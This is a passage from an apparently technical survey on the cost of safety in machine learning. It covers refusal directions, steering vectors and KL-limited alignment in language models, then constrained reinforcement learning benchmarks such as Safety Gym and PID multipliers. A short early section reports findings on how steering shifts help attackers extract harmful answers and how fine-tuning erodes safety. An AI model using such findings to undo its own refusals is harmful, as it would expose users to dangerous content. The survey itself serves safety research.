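A more serious simplification is that a single average shift stands in for the shifts of all inputs. Real training changes the weights, which shifts the representation of each input differently. It could move the representation of a request for a nerve agent towards refusal and leave that of an arithmetic problem unchanged. The average shift might then point away from arithmetic even though no arithmetic answer had changed. Young acknowledges that averaging is unsuitable for studying attacks on a model, but it also matters for ordinary use, because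 a good policy avoids a tax by distinguishing between situations.

Evidence is mixed on whether safety is a direction. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which the weights changed most between each raw model and its aligned version. They then trained the aligned models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This made the mathematics training more effective than keeping a random part of the same size, but it also made the harmful training more effective. When they mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics and removed the supposed safety directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping regions of the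 representation.

These results are consistent with Young's formulas, which allow any amount of overlap, but they suggest that a developer may struggle to find a v that represents safety and not learning in general. There may also be more than one such v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, in two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that the model cannot fulfil or that are too vague. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found partly separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and out of caution. Pushing a model along one or the other changed the reason it gave for refusing. Each direction could have its own angle to arithmetic, so a single tax rate may depend on which direction the researcher picked.

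Geometry does, however, predict some effects on safety very well. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how closely various artificial shifts lined up with a model's refusal direction. The closer the match, the less a shift helped attackers get harmful answers, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96 across models in the simplest setting. Young needs a corresponding result for capabilities.

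The restriction to small changes also matters. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which training on harmless tasks damages safety. It gives conditions under which the model's drift into safety-sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the fourth power. A first-order calculation at the start of training would therefore show no damage.

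### The closest thing to a test

A proper test would measure the directions before safety training, predict the change in each capability, and compare the predictions with the actual changes after training. It would have to repeat this at several widths to check the split between τ₀ and crowding.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) comes nearest, and mentions Young's theory as a possible reading of the results. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings. Most of the better answers were long pieces of analysis, and the rest were correct calls to a software tool. Over eight training runs, accuracy at copying three details from a filing barely changed (−0.55 percentage points). Accuracy fell by 3.52 points for writing tool calls and by 30 points for sorting questions into five categories, where the right answer was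 just a label.

Taxes clearly can differ between tasks, as this theory and almost any other would predict. Yuan measured no angles, used one model size and had no safety tasks. Yuan's preferred explanation is that the task whose format was least like the long answers suffered most, but Yuan did not measure that similarity either. Scoring made a large difference partway through training, when accuracy at copying details was 62% under strict marking and 99% under a marker that accepted "1" for "Item 1".

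Young also shows that the geometry is consistent with null-space projection and model averaging, two ways of limiting the damage from training. Young does not count this as evidence, because any theory that allows partial tradeoffs would be too.

### A cost that grows with the square

At a right angle, Young's formulas give no cost to capability at all. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, explain why there may still be one. Steering leaves a model's weights alone and adds a fixed vector to its representation each time it runs. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned) and measure helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer. If r is the strength of the vector, s₀ the starting score and p₀ the starting probability, their bounds have the form

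$$s(r) \ge \tanh(kr + \operatorname{artanh} s_0), \qquad p(r) \le \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2r^2\right)},$$

where k and q depend on the model and the behaviour. (The second formula is the tightest version of theirs, without two correction factors.) Safety at first rises in proportion to r, while helpfulness falls with its square. The square arises because the vector acts as random noise on unrelated questions. It raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, and since probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, the answers that rise gain more than the others lose.

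If we treat the bounds as exact and set k = q = 0.5, a model that starts with a safety score of −0.5 and an accuracy of 60% moves to −0.05 and 57% at strength 1, 0.60 and 46% at strength 2.5, and 0.96 and 27% at strength 5. Raising the strength from 0 to 2.5 therefore produces most of the safety gain but less than half of the accuracy loss.

Wolf and colleagues found curves of roughly this shape in Llama 2 13B, testing helpfulness with multiple-choice questions and programming problems. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive. The match is less close than it looks, because they chose k to fit each safety curve. The fitted values ranged from 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the model's representation were only 0.1 to 0.4.

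Nearly all the assumptions concern the learner. The network must represent aligned and misaligned answers so that a flat boundary separates them, and the steering vector must disturb everything else at random. The only condition on the task is that the test questions are unrelated to the behaviour being changed. A perfect policy would lose nothing on such questions, so the quadratic drop in performance comes from steering. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning need not create the same noise.

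### The best reward for a given KL

For one kind of tradeoff in language models, researchers can calculate the limit exactly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, fix a starting model π₀ and a reward model r, and ask how much reward any method could gain for a given KL. When β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its gain in average reward is

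$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

Suppose a model answers a prompt safely half the time, and a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the best model answers safely 73% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.11, and no algorithm can achieve a higher rate of safe answers at that KL. Complete safety on this prompt would need a KL of 0.69.

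The gain also equals the covariance between the reward and the rescaled weights e^{r/β} under the starting model. Researchers can therefore estimate the whole curve before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the limit, using Zephyr-7B for safety and Pythia-1B for summarizing Reddit posts. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit throughout. The other three fell well short at every KL tested, despite an extensive search for good settings. These were PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The limit covers every possible policy, so part of the shortfall could come from the set of policies the network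 can represent and part from the training.

Best-of-N needs a lot of compute to close the gap. Reaching the far end of the curve took almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is a tax of about a million percent by Leike's conversion to compute.

This curve depends on the reward model, the starting model and the KL limit. Only the reward model, which represents the requirement, belongs to the task. The other two belong to the learner. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from errors in the reward model grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Averaging several reward models removes errors that are independent across the models, but not errors they share.

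The calculation doesn't include a capability score either, because it uses KL as a proxy for the skills the model keeps. KL can overstate or understate the loss of skill. If a model used to open 1% of its answers with "Sure" and now always does, its KL is at least 4.6, though it may solve as many problems as before. If it forgets how to answer one rare kind of question, the average KL can stay close to zero.

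### When safety and capability share the same questions

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, come closest to describing the task itself. They consider a developer who teaches an aligned model a new skill while a penalty, λ, keeps it close to a set of safe answers. Let D(x) be the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and let μ_s(x) and μ_f(x) be the answers that the safety data and the new task call for. The shortfall in the new skill, measured by the average log-probability of the right answers, is at most

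$$\lambda \sum_{x\ \text{in both}} D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_s(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If 10% of the safety prompts also belong to the new task, the KL between the desired answers is 2 on those prompts, and λ is 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.1. The shortfall is zero if the datasets share no prompts or if the desired answers are the same on every shared prompt. For example, refusing to explain nerve agents does not conflict with helping with Python, whatever the angles inside the model.

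Shared prompts and conflicting answers are features of the task. The proof assumes that the learner is perfectly optimized and can give the task's answers on every task prompt and the safety answers everywhere else. A real network may confuse prompts that are completely separate in the proof. The formula is also an upper limit on the loss, so it guarantees a small loss when there is little overlap but sets no minimum when there is a lot.

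The experiments are less direct than the theory. Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Orca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and measured safety by how well the model fit that collection. They then trained it on other data. Programming tasks, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, produced the smallest shortfall, while the more similar Alpaca instructions produced a larger one. The datasets also differ in other ways, so overlap may not fully explain the difference.

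They also replaced the penalty on safety data with a limit on how far the weights could move, which resembles Young's budget B. The model stayed close to its original behaviour but learned less of the new task. When the two methods reach the same level of safety, this extra loss in learning comes from the learner, since the prompts and the desired answers are the same.

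## Safety Gym results and the effect of changing the network

Simulated robots allow a cleaner comparison than language models do, because researchers can keep the robot, the obstacles and the limit on safety violations the same, train different learners, and measure how much return each one loses. Much of this work uses the Safety Gym benchmark or its successor. Early Safety Gym results suggested that safety greatly reduces return.

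### Robots, tasks and hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots. Point slides around a plane, using one motor to turn and another to drive. Car steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds, and Doggo walks on four legs. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press whichever button is lit, or push a box to a target. The obstacles are circles on the floor that it must not enter, fragile vases, pillars, buttons it should not press, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

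The robot earns reward for progress towards its goal and a bonus for reaching it. Each time step in which it does something unsafe adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues limited the average cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could act unsafely in up to 2.5% of steps on average. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 constrained environments.

The Safety Gym experiments compared five algorithms, with three random seeds per environment. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that limit how far the policy moves in each update. In these experiments, they ignored the safety cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at every update. All five used small networks with two layers of 256 units.

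### The 2019 scores

To combine the environments, Ray and colleagues divided each score by PPO's score in the same environment and averaged the results:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

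The two Lagrangian algorithms stayed close to the cost limit, but their returns were 76% and 67% lower than PPO's. CPO lost much less return, but it exceeded the limit by more than half as much as PPO did, so its return was not achieved at the same level of safety. Ray and colleagues concluded that costs and rewards "trade off against each other meaningfully", which is correct as a description of these five algorithms.

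The task's part of the tax is F(∞) − F(25), the difference between the best possible return without the budget and with it. Neither return is known for Safety Gym, and the linear program that solves small tasks can't compute them because the states are continuous and the layouts practically endless. The results therefore don't show that staying safe requires giving up two thirds of the return or more.

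PPO is also an arbitrary reference point. In the Point environments, unconstrained TRPO earned 1.436 times as much as PPO, so PPO was clearly well short of the best policy there. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 times as much as PPO in the same environments. The same behaviour by the safe robot is therefore a loss of 44% relative to PPO and 61% relative to TRPO. Ray and colleagues warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and that the scores did not represent the best each type of algorithm could do.

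### A robot that mostly stands still

The concavity of the frontier allows a rough check on the scores. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that robots in the benchmark's successor start each episode clear of obstacles, so a robot can avoid all cost by not moving. Its return is then roughly zero. Suppose a robot tosses a weighted coin before each episode and either runs the unconstrained PPO policy or stays still. If it runs PPO a quarter of the time, it gets a quarter of PPO's return at a quarter of PPO's cost. Since PPO scores 1.0 on both scales, this robot's normalized return equals its normalized cost however the coin is weighted. A constrained learner with a cost rate of 0.245 should therefore have a normalized return of at least 0.245.

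| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian return | Coin toss at the same cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | Coin toss at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| Fewer obstacles | 0.354 | 0.299 | 0.509 | 0.336 |
| More obstacles | 0.126 | 0.19 | 0.153 | 0.195 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.238 | 0.374 | 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.218 | 0.054 | 0.277 |

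Overall, PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as a robot that stands still three quarters of the time and ignores safety otherwise. With more obstacles, both Lagrangian algorithms did worse than a robot that chooses randomly between standing still and ignoring safety. The comparison is approximate, because the cost rates cover all of training while the returns come from the end, and because a gremlin can run into a robot that is standing still. These errors could change the close results, but not the ones for Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward.

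The coin toss satisfies the benchmark's constraint, which applies to the average, although an operator would not want it because it concentrates all the accidents in a few reckless episodes. Any return below the coin toss's is therefore part of the learner's gap. For Doggo, the cause of the gap is fairly easy to see. Ray and colleagues observed that Doggo learned to walk well without the constraint and other robots learned to avoid obstacles with it, but no constrained algorithm learned to do both at once.

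### Planning inside a learned simulator

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added more robots and tasks, a library of 16 algorithms, and camera images as an alternative to distance sensors. It also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating, so scores from the two versions are only roughly comparable.

The 2019 algorithms are model-free, meaning they adjust the policy directly from experience without predicting what an action will lead to. A world model is a network that makes these predictions. It compresses each camera image into a short code, and uses the code and a proposed action to predict the next code, reward and cost. The learner can then try out actions in this learned simulator without moving the robot.

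SafeDreamer adds cost predictions to DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm of this type. In one variant, the robot plans before every action. It samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions and uses the world model to estimate the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences stay within the cost budget, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost. It samples new sequences around the ones it kept, repeats this for six rounds, and carries out only the first action of the result. Another variant trains an ordinary policy on episodes simulated by the world model, with a multiplier on cost, and doesn't plan while the robot is running.

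Huang, Ji and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with LAMBDA, a world-model method from 2022, on five tasks with camera images. After 2 million steps, the SafeDreamer variant without online planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost. Both methods had a safety-cost budget of 2, but LAMBDA's default was 25, so its settings may not have suited the tighter limit.

The comparison with DreamerV3 says more about the tax, because DreamerV3 has much the same world model and no constraint. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1 (the Point robot reaching goals or pushing a box, with fewer obstacles), SafeDreamer matched its return at almost no cost. Huang, Ji and colleagues give exact figures for two racing tasks:

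| Task | DreamerV3 return | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (no skidding) | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (no hitting barriers) | 32.2 | 56.36 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

The measured tax is 1.5% on Car-Racing and 21% on FormulaOne. On FormulaOne, randomly choosing between running DreamerV3 and standing still, with the odds set to match SafeDreamer's cost, would give a reward of about 0.25, a hundredth of SafeDreamer's. In 2019, by contrast, the constrained learners did roughly as well as this kind of random choice.

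A larger network alone does not seem to explain the improvement. On two tasks with sensor readings instead of images, Huang, Ji and colleagues gave the model-free algorithms four layers of 512 units instead of the usual two layers of 64. These algorithms reduced their costs but still earned little reward, even though they were allowed a cost of 2 and SafeDreamer was allowed none. An accurate simulator isn't enough either. The researchers also tried a planner that used the real simulator. It looked only 15 steps ahead, with no estimate of later costs, and struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. SafeDreamer has a critic, a separate network that estimates what happens after the plan ends.

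The quality of the world model also mattered. In tests that changed one component at a time, the size of the model's internal representation and its training to reconstruct images strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce safety violations. This is direct evidence that a network's design can limit safety while the task stays the same.

SafeDreamer's variants also differed in whether they found the best known way to push the box in PointPush1, which is for the robot to wedge its front into a gap in the box and then drive. The variant that trained a policy in imagination found it, but the variants that planned online rarely did, probably because they considered too few action sequences and those were too short.

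### Extra information during training

A robot's camera shows only part of its surroundings, while a simulator records the exact position of everything. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner some of the simulator's data during training, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. A second world model learns from this data. The critics, which estimate future reward and cost, receive input from both models, and training pushes the camera-based model's internal representations towards ones that include the extra information. After training, the robot runs on camera images alone.

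Comparing PIGDreamer with SafeDreamer gives an unusually clear measurement of a learner's gap, because both receive the same kind of input when they are in use. On a task from GUARD, another safety benchmark, a four-legged robot has to reach goals among eight hazards. SafeDreamer earned a reward of 2.54 with a safety cost of 1.00, and PIGDreamer earned 14.18 with a safety cost of 0.92. A camera-based policy could therefore earn 14.18, and SafeDreamer fell more than 11 points short because of how it was trained.

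The results depended on how the learner used the records. In an alternative method, a teacher policy that could see the records trained a student that could not, and the student achieved a return of only 1.32 on the same task, at a cost of 10.52. PIGDreamer's advantage was also smaller on other tasks. Across three GUARD tasks, its average return was 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, with 28% more training time, but with a humanoid robot both had costs above 10 against a budget of 2.

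Huang, Wang and colleagues also set PIGDreamer beside published scores for model-free algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium. The budgets differ a good deal: 25 for the model-free algorithms and 2 for PIGDreamer. The inputs and the information available in training differ too. The paper also reports two sets of scores for PIGDreamer that do not agree, so both are given here, with return first and cost second:

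| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PIGDreamer, one set | PIGDreamer, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 23.2 / 28.2 | 22.2 / 26.2 | 14.5 / 4.2 | 17.4 / 0.9 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.4 / 29.4 | 9.5 / 25.1 | 18.2 / 6.8 | 11.0 / 1.2 |
| PointPush1 | 4.8 / 25.5 | 0.6 / 21.7 | 15.6 / 0.4 | 17.1 / 1.15 |
| PointButton1 | 6.8 / 29.8 | 7.5 / 26.3 | 9.6 / 12.5 | 6.0 / 2.0 |

On PointPush1, PIGDreamer earned at least three times as much as CPO at a small fraction of the cost. Since loosening the budget can only raise the frontier, F(25) on this task must be at least as high as PIGDreamer's return, and both model-free algorithms fell more than 10 points below it. (Some of that gap could come from their sensors, if cameras show something useful that distance readings leave out.)

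CarGoal1 is harder to interpret, because the model-free algorithms earned more reward at a much higher cost. The scores might lie at two points on the same frontier, or either learner might be well below it. On PointButton1, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave the robot itself access to the extra information, and it still did no better. Lack of that information therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but the learner could have other weaknesses.

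### A planner underneath the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides the robot's work between learning and conventional planning. The learned policy chooses a nearby point for the robot to move to. A trajectory optimizer then calculates a smooth path towards that point, keeping at least a set distance from every obstacle, and a separate controller follows the path. If the policy picks a point inside a hazard, the path stops short of the hazard. The policy can therefore learn from reward alone, with no cost term.

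They tested this on the box-pushing tasks from the original Safety Gym, with a budget of zero for every method. The table gives the proportion of episodes in which the robot delivered the box, followed by the average cost. Ant is a four-legged robot, and tasks ending in 2 have more obstacles.

| Task | With trajectory optimizer | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 84% / 0.00 | 77% / 5.04 | 8% / 1.39 |
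| CarPush1 | 88% / 0.00 | 83% / 14.44 | 11% / 3.64 |
| AntPush1 | 79% / 0.48 | 2% / 9.35 | 0% / 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 57% / 0.00 | 40% / 27.40 | 2% / 4.73 |
| CarPush2 | 58% / 0.25 | 38% / 41.58 | 0% / 7.28 |

The trajectory optimizer completed the task more than half the time while rarely or never entering a hazard, although TRPO-Lagrangian's results seem to show that avoiding all hazards makes the task almost impossible. On a real robot arm, the optimizer delivered the box in 8 of 10 trials and TRPO-Lagrangian delivered it in none. Neither method hit an obstacle.

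Yang and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. When they replaced the optimizer with a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian to reach nearby points safely, the Point robot's return fell from 5.69 to −0.87 and its cost rose from 0 to 24.16. Adding their path-following controller to PPO-Lagrangian did not help much. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the optimizer.

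It relies on knowledge that the other methods have to learn. The designers specified which objects were dangerous, gave it noisy measurements of their positions, and assumed that the obstacles never move. When they gave it exact positions, the return of a simple robot called Mass rose from 4.31 to 10.00, still at zero cost. Sensor noise had cut that robot's return by more than half, because a robot that is unsure where the obstacles are has to stay farther away from them.

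The planner is also slow, averaging 0.083 seconds per step against 0.00017 for a plain network. If running time is a fair measure of computation, the planner uses nearly 500 times as much, which is a tax of almost 50,000% by Leike's conversion. The delay might not matter for a robot that pushes boxes, but it could for a fast vehicle.

### Left, right or straight ahead

A policy network can also be unable to represent the safe behaviour. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car with an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should steer left if it starts on the left and right if it starts on the right. The usual networks are continuous, so a small change in position produces only a small change in steering. At some position between the two starting points, the network must therefore output a steering angle of zero,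 and the car drives into the obstacle.

They prove a more general version of this. Suppose cars start at every point on a ring around a pillar, all following the same continuous policy and heading for one open area. As they drive, the ring stretches and bends but never breaks, because neighbouring cars stay close together. The whole ring can't reach the open area without crossing the pillar, so at least one car must crash. The result holds for every training algorithm and for networks of any size, as long as the policy is continuous. A larger network could narrow the range of bad starting points but not eliminate it.

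In some tasks, a continuous policy can stay safe only by always passing on the same side. A car that starts on the other side then has to cross the whole road. This lowers the return, and the loss comes entirely from the policy class.

In Zou and colleagues' method, the network outputs several candidate actions with a weight for each, and the car takes the action with the highest weight. When a different action gains the highest weight, the steering can jump from left to right. They tested this in simulation with a parked obstacle and with a crossing vehicle. With random starting positions, their method and a good continuous policy earned similar returns, and both appeared safe. The two differed only when the car started within a centimetre of the centre line, where the continuous policy failed. A real warehouse robot with a continuous policy also collided when it started in the centre.

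How much this limitation matters depends on the requirement. Suppose cars' starting positions are spread evenly across a 4-metre-wide road and the bad range is 2 centimetres wide. One episode in 200 would then end in a crash, which would hardly matter if the requirement is an average cost of at most 25. But no policy in the class could meet a requirement that no car ever crashes.

### Training with a budget of zero

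A budget of zero also changes the comparison between training algorithms. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains why CPO often produces overly cautious policies under such a budget. When CPO is over budget, it devotes each update entirely to reducing cost as fast as possible. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another causes an accident. An untrained robot sometimes chooses the harmful action. The quickest way to reduce accidents may be to stop entering the room, so CPO never learns to choose the rewarding action there. In the paper's worked example, the update rule alone prevents a robot that initially enters the room half the time from ever earning more than half the best return, although a perfectly safe policy earns all of it.

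SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cut in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. This gives the robot some chance to learn the safe action before it gives up on the room. For tasks with finitely many states, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that small enough steps bring improvement under certain conditions.

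They compared SB-TRPO with ten other model-free algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained every method for 20 million steps with the same type of policy and set the cost limits of the other ten to zero. In PointGoal2, the Point robot reaches goals among many obstacles. Some of the results for this task are below. FOCOPS and CUP are two later constrained algorithms.

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes with no violation |
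|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

SB-TRPO got a much higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian at about the same average cost, so changing the update rule recovered some of the lost return. But none of the methods came near the budget of zero, and CPO did worse on both return and cost than a robot that never moved would have. SB-TRPO's cost of 18 is closer to the old budget of 25 than to zero, and about a third of its episodes included a violation.

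SB-TRPO had little advantage over CPO in a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit. Both stayed safe in every episode and earned almost the same reward. Wagner and colleagues also tried raising the other algorithms' budget from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, those algorithms became noticeably less safe but earned little more reward. The frontiers for those tasks may be nearly flat in that range, in which case strict safety sacrifices little reward there, or the algorithms may have made poor use of the extra budget.

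World models do far better on PointGoal2. Huang, Wang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer reached a return of 11.61 at a cost of 1.31 after about 4 million steps, nearly five times SB-TRPO's return at less than a tenth of its cost. PIGDreamer used camera images, had extra information during training and was given a cost budget of 2. The two papers' experiments were not designed to match, so the exact ratio means little. Still, PIGDreamer's return is higher than the one CUP earned at a cost of 110, and it would be surprising if differences in set-up explained the whole improvement.

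Wagner and colleagues suggest that the remaining violations come partly from problems all their methods share, such as rare cost signals and noisy estimates. The policy class could be another cause, though they did not test this. Every method they compared used a small network that outputs a single average action with random variation around it, and this type of policy has trouble choosing between left and right.

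The trajectory optimizer provides the best evidence that gains can persist with a budget of zero, since it recorded no cost in three of the five tasks above. With a zero budget, SafeDreamer's cost was close to zero on the two tasks with sensor readings. With images it needed a budget of 2, because its cost model predicts a small positive cost even in perfectly safe situations, so a planner with a limit of zero would reject every plan. The variant without online planning could use a zero budget on some image tasks, but it needed more data.

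Yang and colleagues ran each policy for 50 episodes, so even a measured cost of zero is limited evidence of safety. A policy that completes 50 episodes without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as 6% per episode, at 95% confidence. A test of that length would probably miss the narrow range of bad starting points that Zou and colleagues found.

### What a better score says about the task

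A safe policy that earns a certain return proves that the task allows at least that much. With $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ for all the policies that researchers have tested on a task,

$$F(d) \;\ge\; \max_i \,\{\, J_R(\pi_i) \;:\; J_C(\pi_i) \le d \,\}.$$

Testing new learners can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound. On PointPush1, at a cost close to zero, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.68 in tests by Yang and colleagues, and their trajectory optimizer scored 5.29. PIGDreamer later scored 15.6 or 17.1, depending on which of its two reported scores is right. It used different sensors and the newer version of the environment, but the scales are probably comparable because CPO's returns in the two versions are similar (5.47 and 4.8). Treating the trajectory optimizer's score as the task frontier would therefore have underestimated the frontier by a factor of about three.

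When several learners all do badly on a task, that is only weak evidence that the task sets the limit, especially if the learners are alike. On AntPush1, Yang and colleagues ran five existing safe learning methods, and none delivered the box in more than 2% of episodes. The trajectory optimizer succeeded 79% of the time, so the other methods' failure did not mean that a four-legged robot can't push a box safely through that course. The low scores on PointButton1, which extra information failed to improve, could also be due to the learners rather than the task.

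The unconstrained scores are lower bounds as well. The task's part could be large on Car-Racing despite SafeDreamer's 1.5% tax, because a better unconstrained driver might earn much more than DreamerV3 by skidding through the corners, and it could be small on FormulaOne despite the 21% tax, because a better safe driver might close the gap. Settling either case would require a measurement of what an unsafe policy can earn and an upper bound on the return of any safe policy, which might come from calculating how fast a car can physically take the track without touching a barrier.

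## Multiplier oscillation and other ways to state the constraint

World models and planners replace a large part of the learner. A developer can also leave the network alone and change only how the cost budget enters training. In the 2019 Safety Gym tests, both Lagrangian algorithms adjusted the multiplier λ with a simple rule of the following kind. After each batch of episodes with an average cost of $J_C$,

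$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $K_I$ is the multiplier's learning rate. This rule tends to overshoot, so the robot swings between being too reckless and too cautious.

### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

Under this rule, λ is a running total of past violations. It grows as long as the cost is above the budget d, even after the cost has started to fall. It peaks when the cost gets back to d, and by then it is large enough to push the cost well below d. λ then shrinks, reaching its lowest point as the cost rises past d again. The cost and λ oscillate with the same period, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind.

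Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this pattern while training the four-legged robot Doggo. Engineers call a controller that responds to accumulated error an integral controller, and a quarter-cycle lag is typical of a badly tuned one. To explain the swings, Stooke and colleagues used an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Write x for the policy's parameters, f for minus the return and g for the cost minus the budget. Training moves x downhill on f + λg, while λ grows at α times the violation:

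$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha g.$$

Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives a term in $\dot\lambda$, and replacing it with αg gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha g \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the cost back towards the budget, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, meaning that it opposes motion in every direction, the swings die out and training settles on a policy that meets the constraint, but this isn't guaranteed for a deep network.

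The delivery robot with two routes has no friction, because its return and cost are both linear in p, the probability of taking the fast route. Its equation is $\ddot{p} = -\alpha(p - 0.25)$, so p oscillates around the correct value of 0.25 forever. If p varies between 0.15 and 0.35, the expected return varies between 6.6 and 7.4. An experimenter would then measure a tax between 2.6 and 3.4, depending on when training stopped, although the task imposes a tax of exactly 3.

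### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues added a term to λ that is proportional to the current violation. In the differential equation, this appears as the rate of change of the violation:

$$\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta \dot g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta \nabla g \nabla^{\top} g\big)\dot{x} + \alpha g \nabla g = 0.$$

The new matrix can add damping but never remove it. For the two-route robot, the equation becomes $\ddot p + \beta \dot p + \alpha(p-0.25) = 0$, and the oscillation disappears once β reaches 2√α.

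A third term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so λ can rise before the cost reaches the budget. Its effect on the equation is less clearly helpful, because it weakens the spring and the existing friction and adds a force that depends on how the constraint curves in the direction of travel. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. For the two-route robot, whose constraint doesn't curve, it would only slow the oscillation.

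The three terms together make a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in engineering. At each update, the full rule is

$$\Delta = J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow (I + \Delta)_+, \qquad \partial = (J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})_+,$$

$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The derivative term therefore resists increases in cost without holding back decreases. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary multiplier.

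Suppose the cost is 10 above the budget and $K_I$ is 0.01. The ordinary multiplier rises by 0.1 per update, so it takes 100 updates to rise by 10. A proportional term with $K_P = 1$ adds 10 immediately and drops to zero as soon as the cost is back within the budget. The integral term is still necessary because the robot usually needs some penalty even at the budget to keep it from going over again.

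### PID multipliers in Safety Gym

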